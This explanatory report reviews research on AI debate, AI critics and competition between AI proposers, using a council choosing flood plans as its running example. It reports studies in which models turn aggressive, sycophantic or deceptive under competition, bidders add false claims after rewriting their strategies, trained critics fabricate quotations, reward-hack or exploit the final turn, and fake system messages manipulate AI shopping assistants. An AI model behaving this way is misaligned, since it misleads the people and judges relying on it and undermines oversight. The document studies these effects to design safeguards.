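Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their stated confidence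 was only slightly better than always saying 50% after a debate, and worse than that after a consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate raised accuracy by 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics, but the effect of consultancy depended on prior beliefs. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 15 points for the mainstream group and only 5 points for sceptics, and the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

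In the trial by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who started with a false general belief about a technology, such as that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Among people with the correct general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%. Debate seems to have corrected many mistaken people, but as a group they were still less accurate than random guessing. A councillor who is sure that pumps never work may be just as hard to correct.

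Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the experiment and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident ones. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate with each other for a few minutes, which did not improve their accuracy (63% were right before the discussion and 62% after it). A council might do as well by voting without discussion as soon as the proposers finish.

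### An adviser who is usually right

Consultancy does badly in these trials partly because the consultant is wrong half the time. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. If those rates held and the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than they did with debate. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

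*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic adviser. Its 192 participants answered difficult questions and could talk to a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made no overall difference to accuracy but helped when the model was wrong.

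In another study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened whether or not the model had also advised them on how to do the research.

Hearing the other side is therefore most useful when the judge would otherwise trust somebody who is mistaken. If nearly all flood plans were sound, the council would gain little on average from rivals' criticism, but it might still want to hear it because one failed flood defence could do great damage.

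### When another model is the judge

Debate has been less reliable with AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same questions to models that were weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
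| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the larger models could already answer most of the questions. To study how debate affects prior beliefs, they also gave the models a belief about each topic, which was false half the time. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and that of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, but it hardly changed the accuracy of the other large models. Three small open-source models, including Gemma, were on average 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate after debate, depending on how the researchers instilled the belief. These results are difficult to interpret, partly because the researchers usually instructed a model both to keep its assigned belief and to revise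 it if the arguments were good enough.

In panels of seven AI judges that were all copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often (16.5% of the time) than incorrect ones (8.6%). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where minority judges gave up 11.1% of correct answers and 27.8% of incorrect ones. The mixed panels also used different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the reversal.

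*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to the council's problem. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a computer program or solved a logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Neither condition required a model to defend an answer it considered wrong.

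The study tested five pairs of strong and weak models. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. Judges in these pairs approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but rejected right answers about as often as they did without the critic. A council would want this from its critics, since it would catch more flawed plans without rejecting more sound ones.

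The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer for itself much less often once it had a critique to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treats its criticism as a claim to check. This is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

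They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same is true of flood plans, the council could ask for one written criticism of each plan and skip the rebuttals.

Critics may help AI judges partly because these judges are too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the three best small judges it tested made about 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. A critic that leans towards rejection can offset this bias. It would help less, and might do harm, if the judge were already too suspicious.

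Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained their critic to win. They trained a model, the solver, on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer as correct. This kind of training tends to produce reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task well. They then added a critic that competed with the solver for the judge's votes. If six of eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

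Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the solver was learning to give answers the judge would accept even when they were wrong. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, since on a task with no answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

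The critic became less honest about correct solutions during training. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to. Training debaters to win can also teach them to exploit the judge's errors, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to prevent this. A critic that objects to almost everything can therefore still be useful in training, as long as the judge can tell good objections from bad ones.

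### Real flaws and invented ones

When a critic reviews one answer and has no rival answer to promote, researchers can measure both how many real flaws it finds and how many it invents. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's study of a model called CriticGPT, was an early attempt. Contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated critiques of it from 1 to 7. They considered whether each critique found the planted bug and any other serious problems, and whether it included imaginary bugs or nitpicks. The ratings had to account for false and trivial complaints because a critic can find more real bugs just by writing a longer list.

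Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, applied a similar idea to scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, and had 12 AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, read both the altered and the original versions.

The best reviewers found most of the errors. Skepthical caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% and 81%. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing caught less than 3% in either field.

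The type of error also mattered. In astrophysics, a reviewer that could run code found 91% of the numerical errors, but no reviewer found more than 47% of the places where a paper misrepresented a work it cited. An AI critic might therefore be good at finding a mistake in the pump plan's budget, but worse at finding where the plan misrepresents a rainfall study.

Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10% on the original papers, and mathematics was the main source of false positives. These rates are encouraging, but Zubeldia and colleagues assessed each criticism separately, whereas the toy model's false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans that receive any unfounded criticism. If a critic makes ten points about every plan and each point has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 40% of sound plans will receive at least one invented criticism.

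Researchers may also count a real flaw as an invented one. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for unstated limitations in scientific papers, reports on 100 criticisms that didn't match any limitation on the official list. The researchers judged that 40 identified a real limitation in more detail than the list did, another 27 were plausibly valid, and only 13 were plainly incorrect. They were assessing their own system, so they may have been generous, but the official list was clearly incomplete.

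Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem when real flaws are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes automated checks on the products of MagicSchool, an education company, and warns that a 1% rate can overwhelm reviewers. If one output in a thousand is bad and the checks always catch it, a 1% rate still produces about ten false alarms for each real failure. Serious flaws are probably much more common in flood plans, so a 1% rate would be less of a problem for the council.

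According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl permanently stopped offering rewards for finding security bugs after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. People could check any single report, but there were too many to check them all. A council that relies on engineers to check criticism may need to limit how much each proposer can submit.

*Refute-or-Promote* also describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to look for errors, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. One practical test was enough to show that the flaw didn't exist. A council with many rivals could try to learn more by counting how many make the same criticism, but it would learn little from the count if the rivals tend to make the same mistakes.

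*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) provides perhaps the closest evidence on plans. It tested AI models on written requirements, the documents that state what a new system has to do. The models raised no false alarms when they assessed whether requirements were correct or appropriate. They raised the most when assessing conformance, where the rate varied widely between runs. The council should therefore want a critic's record on each kind of fault rather than a single overall figure.

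Many developers of AI critics don't measure false alarms. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that errors got past its AI critics in 7.9% of 522 sessions, but gives no figure for how often the critics rejected good work, a limitation it acknowledges. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the critics are excellent or simply object to nearly everything.

OpenAI accepts more missed bugs to avoid false alarms in the AI system that reviews its programmers' code. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) says this is to keep developers' trust, and reports that OpenAI's programmers change their code after 52.7% of the system's comments. The other comments weren't necessarily wrong, since programmers may ignore valid but minor points. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the system, Trębacz reports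 that 80% of reactions to it were positive, but warns that developers may rely on it too much. If a critic rarely raises false alarms, people can become complacent about the flaws it misses.

### What the judges could not do

None of the debate experiments closely resembles a council choosing among three plans.

| Study | What the judge decides | Can the judge reject every option? | What it measures besides accuracy |
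|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether a claim is true or false | No | Confidence in the judge's own answer |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two statements is true | No | Confidence in the judge's own answer |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Which of two answers is right | No | Confidence, and movement towards the model's answer |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether one program or puzzle solution is correct | Yes, but there is only one | Whether the judge checks the critic's claims |
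| Kenton and colleagues | Whether one mathematical answer is correct | Yes, but there is only one | How well verdicts match the true answers |

In a true-or-false question, refuting one side proves the other. If a debater shows that the United States banned supersonic flights, the judge needs no further argument. But if the wall proposer proves that the pumps will fail, the council still doesn't know whether the wall will hold. The three plans could all be bad or all be good enough. Judges should therefore find debates about plans harder than the true-or-false debates in these trials.

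Forcing a choice also hides general distrust, as it did in the experiment with candidates in the invented town of Castelgufo. Suppose 100 councils each choose between a good flood defence plan and a bad one, and debate raises the number choosing the good plan from 60 to 70. If councils could reject both plans, debate might also lead 20 of them to do so. If those 20 would otherwise have chosen as well as the rest, 56 councils would adopt the good plan and 24 the bad one, compared with 60 and 40 without debate. Whether debate helped would then depend on how a bad flood defence compares with none.

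The main results of the two large human trials don't include whether people trusted the debaters less afterwards. Confidence in an answer is a poor measure of that trust, because a judge might be sure that the claim about supersonic flights is true but think that both AI systems argued dishonestly, and so might not consult either again. Researchers could measure trust by asking judges to rate each system before and after the debate, then comparing the ratings with those from a version in which each system only explains its own answer.

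Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. let the judge reject an answer, but their critics did not propose competing answers, so these studies can't show whether a critic's attack on one proposer would benefit another, or whether the judge would think less of the attacker. Most of their tasks also had one correct result, though a computer program is somewhat like a plan because many different programs can do the same job.

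Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a judge who rejects by default. Their work on human judges is theoretical. One of their examples is a plan, a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, accepts the schedule only if enough checks succeed, and rejects it if one fails or she runs out of time.

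Suppose the schedule has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one of them. If the organiser has time for 20 random checks, she has a 2% chance of finding the conflict. More checks would improve her chances, but she could also make a mistake on each one. If she wrongly fails a sound item 1% of the time, she will reject a perfect schedule 18% of the time after 20 checks. If a rival names the two clashing talks, she only has to check those two. The rival can help in this way even if its only aim is to win, and if the clash isn't real, her check will show that.

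## How competition changes what AI systems say about rivals

An AI system competing to have its plan chosen may point out a real fault in a rival's plan, or it may insult the rival. Most of the experiments in the previous section can't show which it would do, because the researchers assigned each system a side or told it to look for errors. Other researchers have put models in direct competition and recorded how their language changed.

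Some studies created the competition by prompting the model, and others by training it on what wins. A council can read a proposer's instructions and ask for different ones, but a habit the model acquired in training may persist whatever its instructions are.

### A debate in which the loser is removed

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary discussion among AI models with a contest for survival. They gave several models the same task and neutral names such as "Agent A". In each round, the models saw every proposal from earlier rounds, then submitted new ones at the same time. In the competitive version, they told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the losing agent would "receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform". They also told each model that its first priority was to complete the task, and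 didn't tell it to criticise anyone.

The main group (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on three tasks: answering hard factual questions that require searching, writing research proposals, and writing short persuasive essays on social topics.

Another model then rated each answer from 0 to 4 for four kinds of language:

- Puffery is grandiose praise of one's own proposal that nobody can check, much as in advertising law.
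- Incendiary tone is emotional language meant to provoke fear, anger or urgency.
- Aggressiveness is language that belittles opponents or presents their ideas as incomplete or inferior.
- Sycophancy is excessive flattery of the judge or the other agents.

The over-competition score matches the average of the four ratings. For persuasive essays under competition, it is

$$\frac{1.80 + 1.62 + 1.17 + 0.13}{4} = 1.18$$

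The last column below gives the share of correct answers for factual search and factuality for the other tasks. To measure factuality, Ma and colleagues had a model split each answer into separate claims, look for evidence on the web, and score each claim 0 if false, 0.5 if partly true and 1 if true.

| Task | Condition | Over-competition | Aggressiveness alone | Accuracy or factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
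| Factual search | Ordinary debate | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| | Competition | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| | Competition with a fair judge | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Research proposal | Ordinary debate | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| | Competition | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| | Competition with a fair judge | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essay | Ordinary debate | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| | Competition | 1.18 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
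| | Competition with a fair judge | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Competition affected the two open-ended tasks much more than factual search. Ma and colleagues suggest that a task with no right answer leaves more room for competitive tactics. Aggressiveness rose most in the research proposal task, which is the closest of the three to writing a flood plan.

The share of cases in which a model's answers moved measurably away from the topic also rose from 15% to 81% on persuasive essays, but it fell from 25% to 17% on research proposals. Competition therefore doesn't always distract models from the task.

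### Harsh criticism and false criticism

Only one of the four ratings, aggressiveness, is mainly about rivals. An essay that calls for legalising cultured meat "before it's too late" can score highly for incendiary tone without mentioning another proposal.

Even the aggressiveness score doesn't measure whether criticism is false. In one example that Ma and colleagues published, a model wrote that a rival's tax on companies assumed they wouldn't move abroad, then called all the other proposals "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". Both the reasonable objection and the abuse could raise the score, because its definition includes presenting a rival's idea as incomplete. The wall proposer's true warning that the pumps have no backup generators might raise it too.

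The fall in factuality also doesn't show whether the models made more false claims about their rivals, their own proposals or the topic, because the measure averages over all the claims in an answer.

The toy model shows why the council needs to know which plans the models criticise. Suppose that 20% of plans are flawed and that, without competition, rivals criticise 60% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones. A criticised plan then has a 60% chance of being flawed. If competition leads rivals to criticise 90% of flawed plans and still 10% of sound ones, that chance rises to 69%. But if they also criticise 40% of sound plans, it falls to 36%, although the aggressiveness score would rise in both cases.

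The scores also may not measure tone accurately. Ma and colleagues gave the rating model detailed definitions and examples, but they don't report checking its ratings against human ones. A model may rate a forceful essay as aggressive when people wouldn't, or miss a polite smear. Small rating errors couldn't explain increases as large as those on the open-ended tasks, provided the model made the same errors in both conditions. The increase from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual search is less certain.

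A bigger problem is that the prompt combines a single winner, a zero-sum game and a threat of removal, which Ma and colleagues didn't test separately. A model might take the threat as a cue to play a character in a dramatic contest. A council would be more likely to say "we will adopt one of these three plans", and the experiment can't show how much hostility that would produce. It does show that a few sentences can make models much more hostile without any instruction to attack.

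The models' own explanations are poor evidence of what caused this behaviour. After the debates, Ma and colleagues told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked about its tactics. o3 blamed the rules for its over-competitive behaviour in 7% of cases when told it had won and 86% when told it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 42% when told it had won and 2% when told it had lost. The explanations changed with the reported result, although the debates were the same.

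Ma and colleagues also ran the contest with ten models instead of four, and aggressiveness fell on every task: from 1.17 to 0.96 on persuasive essays, from 1.59 to 0.90 on research proposals, and from 0.31 to 0.16 on factual search. This fits the idea that a larger field weakens the incentive to attack, as it seems to in elections. But the larger group included some generally less combative models, such as ChatGPT-4o, so the difference may have nothing to do with the number of rivals.

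### What a judge or a vote changes

In the condition with a fair judge, another model commented publicly on every proposal after each round. For the open-ended tasks, it scored proposals for comprehensiveness, detail, feasibility and novelty, and pointed out their drawbacks. On research proposals, this almost eliminated aggressiveness, which fell from 1.59 to 0.18, but reduced puffery only from 2.62 to 1.76. If proposers of flood plans responded the same way, a council that published a review of each plan would hear fewer attacks but still a lot of puffery.

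Calmer language didn't always come with better answers. On factual search, the fair judge reduced accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10, and from 0.23 to 0.10 with ten models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search requires. Another possibility is that the judge, which scored answers on how accurate they seemed, sometimes steered the models towards the same wrong answer. A judge that can't check the facts may therefore make models more polite but less accurate as a group.

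A biased judge that always praised one favourite also reduced aggressiveness, but it made the models more sycophantic. Lower aggressiveness is therefore not a reliable sign of a fair process.

In another version, the models voted for the worst proposal in each round, and the loser was eliminated. The proposals were less aggressive than in the basic contest, scoring 0.69 for persuasive essays and 0.31 for research proposals, but the models' explanations of their votes scored between 1.33 and 1.85. Some hostility there is unsurprising, since the models had to say which proposal was worst. More worryingly, they increasingly seemed to give opponents bad reviews to protect themselves. The rating for this behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on persuasive essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research proposals. Asking the flood proposers to rank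 each other's plans could encourage them to do the same.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also adapt to competition without further training, by revising its instructions after seeing a result. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolving Deception*, using 50 invented contests between two AI bidders for a client's business. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements.

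GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, which compared each bidder's statements with the facts about that bidder. After a contest, a bidder reflected on why it had won or lost, then rewrote its strategy.

All six models that Ying and colleagues tested won more often after the revision, even when their original instructions didn't mention deception. The share of their messages that contained a false claim also rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%, the same share as when the model had explicit permission to deceive but no revision.

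The size of these changes is uncertain because the figures for the bidders before revision are hard to interpret. They match the results for contests in which each bidder sent one message. The share of contests with a false claim should then equal the share of messages with a false claim, but for the model Qwen they are 88% and 52%. Qwen's win rates are also odd. It won 8% of these contests as the first bidder and 4% as the second, although the client was told to choose one of the two.

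An instruction to be honest had mixed results. In a smaller test on ten contests, Ying and colleagues advised the bidders to win by being the best option and warned them that lying could ruin their reputation. Only about 40% of messages then contained a false claim. But two of the three models made more than five false claims per contest, compared with just under four after revising freely. They seem to have put more lies into fewer messages. These bidders also had permission to deceive, so their instructions conflicted.

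None of this measures disparagement. In the longer contests, Ying and colleagues encouraged bidders to question each other's claims, but the auditor checked a bidder's statements only against that bidder's own profile. If the cheaper developer had falsely said that its rival's websites always crash, the auditor would have had no facts to check the claim against.

### Training on simulated votes

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, which people can't inspect as easily as a revised prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in elections, sales and social media.

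To simulate elections, El and Zou had a model read the biography of a real candidate for Congress and write two versions of a short campaign speech. GPT-4o mini then played 20 voters with different personalities, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each voter explained what it thought of the speeches and chose one. In one method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to produce speeches like the one the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments. They used 1,024 candidates for training and 1,024 others for testing.

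The table compares each trained model with its untrained version. An untrained model competing with itself would get 50% of the votes.

| Model and training method | Votes against the untrained version | Speeches with "disinformation", before and after | Speeches with populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
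| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

El and Zou summarise these results as a 4.9% gain in vote share accompanied by 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. Llama's vote share rose by 4.9 percentage points and its disinformation by 26.2%. With the same training method, Qwen's vote share rose by 2.4 points and its disinformation by 22.3%.

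GPT-4o labelled a speech "disinformation" if it contained any number or statistic that wasn't in the biography, even a correct unemployment rate. Lies without numbers weren't counted. The model writing the speech was given only its own candidate's biography, with no information about an opponent, and was instructed to make that biography compelling while staying faithful to it. The added figures are therefore not evidence of disparagement.

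Some speeches became more hostile towards political opponents in general. In one example, the untrained model called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions had him opposing the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. This attacks a movement rather than a rival candidate. El and Zou didn't count such attacks. They measured populism by looking for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate can use without criticising an opponent.

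The increase in disinformation is small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate rose from 5.7% to 7.0%, or from about 58 speeches to 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disinformation rose in all four trained models, which makes chance less likely. But when El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the average change in disinformation was zero. The trained models still won more votes, so the gain did not depend on extra figures. Populist language increased again, by 19% on average.

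El and Zou provide better support for their measures than Ma and colleagues do. They compared GPT-4o's classifications with human ones for 20 examples of each kind and found good agreement for both election measures. They also tested one of the sales models on people. In 925 choices between product descriptions, people preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time, about the rate predicted using simulated customers. They ran no such test for elections.

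The sales models also wrote only about the product they were selling. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. The equivalent in the flood example would be the wall proposer inventing a fact about its own concrete.

Kenton and colleagues' critic is a better example of training that changes what a model says about somebody else's work. After training, it rarely conceded that a correct solution was correct, even when instructed to. A council that relied on such a critic might not be able to lower its false-alarm rate just by asking it to be fair.

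### AI sellers and their competitors

A limited search in October 2026 found no replication of the Hunger Game Debate with newer models and no study that counted the false claims AI sales agents make about competitors. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports envy-like behaviour in several models, which varied with the context and the opponent, but it studied the models' decisions rather than the accuracy of their criticism.

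*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers some evidence of how AI buyers respond when a seller attacks its competitors. In the study, AI assistants ordered from simulated restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers. The researchers added manipulative text to some of the businesses' descriptions. One restaurant warned of food poisoning and contamination "at nearby restaurants". A more extreme version imitated an emergency system message saying that the authorities had closed a named competitor after an E. coli outbreak.

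GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these tactics, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the fake emergency message. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and fake system messages often led them to give all their business to the manipulative seller. But the emergency message combined a lie about a competitor with a fake command, so its success doesn't show that the lie itself was persuasive. The researchers wrote the attacks, so the experiment can't show whether an AI seller would have invented them.

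The same experiments suggest that some AI buyers might never see a rival's criticism. Depending on the model, the assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. If an AI judge chose flood plans this way, the wall proposer would gain more from submitting its plan early than from exposing a fault in the pumps.

An assistant can also harm a competitor's chances without mentioning the competitor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shopping to study an assistant that chooses which questions to ask a buyer. The assistant can ask about a feature on which a sponsored product does well and skip a feature the buyer cares about more. A separate system, which is not told about the sponsorship, then recommends a product based on the buyer's honest answers and may still choose the wrong one. An assistant that favoured the wall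 could similarly ask councillors how much they want to spend on construction and never ask about maintenance, and the transcript would contain no unfair criticism of the pumps.

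## Rules for criticism between AI proposers

A council that lets AI proposers criticise each other has to decide what they may say and what happens when a criticism is wrong. Election and advertising law offer precedents, but a council choosing a flood plan differs from voters and shoppers, so only some of their lessons apply.

### Voters, shoppers and a judge of plans

| | Voters | Shoppers | Judge of AI plans |
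|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Little, spread over many races | Little, mostly at the moment of purchase | Hours for a council; an AI judge can read everything but may not check it |
| Prior loyalty | Often strong, to a party | Weaker, to a brand | Usually none, though the judge may trust one developer more |
| Ability to check claims | Mostly through journalists | Good for prices, poor for quality before purchase | Can hire engineers or run tests, but can't observe the next thirty years |
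| Repeated dealings | Every few years | Often weekly or monthly | Possibly many jobs with the same systems |
| Cost of producing criticism | Research and airtime | Research, advertising space and the risk of a lawsuit | Almost nothing |

These entries are judgements, not measurements. They suggest that conclusions based on arithmetic or incentives will carry over to AI proposers. A false-alarm rate of 70% makes criticism nearly useless whoever the critic is. Proposers that share a weakness have the same reason not to mention it as rival sellers do, and an attack that reduces support for both its author and its target can still help a third plan.

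The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to AI proposers. Campaign advertisements may change few votes partly because most voters already have a party. A council with no favourite may respond much more strongly to criticism, whether true or false. Backlash is harder to predict. It gives human attackers some reason for restraint, but an AI judge may not penalise a proposer for attacking.

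Criticism also takes an AI proposer much less effort than it takes a human campaigner. In Polborn and Yi's model, voters infer that a candidate who attacks has little to boast about. The council can't infer this about an AI proposer, which can write ten pages praising its own plan as well as forty objections to each rival.

A length limit makes critics choose which points to raise. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained won on almost every problem by writing at length, until they imposed limits of up to 150 words. But a critic can't always explain a subtle error in 150 words.

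An AI judge's ability to read everything is a limited advantage, because the judge may not use it to check answers when it has a critic. Elasky and colleagues sampled correct verdicts from one of the model pairs they tested. The judge had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of the verdicts it reached without a critic, and in 16–31% of those it reached with one.

Dealing with the same systems repeatedly helps the council, because it can record how often each system's criticisms prove false. It can also test the systems beforehand on plans with planted flaws. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit of the critic and the judge.

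### Five rules and their precedents

| Rule | Precedent | Likely effect on false alarms | Main cost | Tests on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise only checkable features, on a measure that applies to every plan | European conditions for comparative advertising | Fewer, if somebody does the checking | Excludes flaws that nobody can measure | None direct |
| Attach evidence | Substantiation in American advertising law | Fewer invented faults, but not fewer selective ones | Proving a real fault takes work | Indirect |
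| Give the target a reply | Counterspeech in American election law | Fewer believed, if the judge is weak | Time, and more hostility | Several, with mixed results |
| Penalise false criticism | Damages in advertising lawsuits | Fewer, if the checks are accurate | Silences some true criticism | Only of related rewards |
| Use a critic that gains nothing from the choice | Independent fact-checkers | Fewer | Less reason to look hard | Several, with mixed results |

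Only the last column describes tests, and no experiment tested the rules together. The likely effects and drawbacks are inferences from the precedents and the toy model.

### Checkable claims and attached evidence

Restricting criticism to checkable features removes insults and vague predictions, which an engineer can neither confirm nor dismiss. The common measure is meant to prevent one-sided comparisons. The council learns little from the pumps' running costs unless it also knows the wall's. The council should publish its measures before it sees any plans, or each proposer will argue for the measure that favours its own plan.

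Criticism under this rule can cause as many mistakes as it prevents if many serious flaws are hard to measure. Suppose that in the toy model the rule cuts the false-alarm rate from 70% to 10%, but also halves the share of flawed plans that rivals criticise, from 80% to 40%. Rivals then criticise 8 of the 20 flawed plans and 8 of the 80 sound ones. A council that rejects every criticised plan makes 20 mistakes, approving 12 flawed plans and rejecting 8 sound ones. It would make the same number with no criticism. If rivals criticise only 40% of flawed plans, their criticism reduces mistakes only when the false-alarm rate is below 10%.

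Requiring evidence makes it harder to invent a fault, if somebody checks the evidence. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely fabricated quotations from the solution it was criticising, and the judge was easy to sway. A program could catch fabricated quotations by searching the solution for the quoted words, but this would not catch selective quotation.

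Evidence is most useful when it leaves the judge little work. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can be reliable enough, if each is easy enough, when one large check of the same total effort isn't. In their example, a reviewer verifies the product of two large grids of numbers. Five small random checks give enough assurance, while redoing the whole multiplication is too error-prone. They assumed how demanding each check would be instead of measuring it with people.

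### The right of reply

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues found no benefit with their ordinary judge. But with the weakened judge, letting the target reply kept the verdicts accurate for longer during training and raised the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge and no reply. A reply therefore seems to matter most when the judge can't check the criticism for itself. However, the target's replies used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

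Who speaks last may matter too. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training a critic that was rewarded only for persuading the judge that a solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. When the critic had both the first reply and the final turn, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then wrong at the end, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving. The published curves come from a single run of each format, but the researchers saw similar behaviour with a stronger judge.

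They suggest two remedies but had tested neither. Both sides could make their final statements at the same time, or the critic could receive a large penalty whenever the target shows that a criticism is spurious.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a criticism that stands is worth 10 to its author, in whatever units its contract or training uses. If the council finds the criticism false, the author gains nothing and pays a penalty $P$. When the council catches false criticism with probability $d$, making a false criticism is worth, on average,

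$$10(1-d) - dP$$

This is negative, so that false criticism doesn't pay, only if

$$P > \frac{10(1-d)}{d}$$

The penalty has to exceed 23.3 if the council catches 30% of false criticisms, but only 2.5 if it catches 80%.

The council will also punish some true criticism by mistake. If it does so with probability $e$, then by the same calculation a penalty above $10(1-e)/e$ deters true criticism as well. A penalty that deters only false criticism has to lie between the two limits, which is possible only if $e$ is below $d$.

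| False criticism caught ($d$) | True criticism punished ($e$) | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.5 | 90 |
| 30% | 10% | 23.3 | 90 |
| 30% | 25% | 23.3 | 30 |
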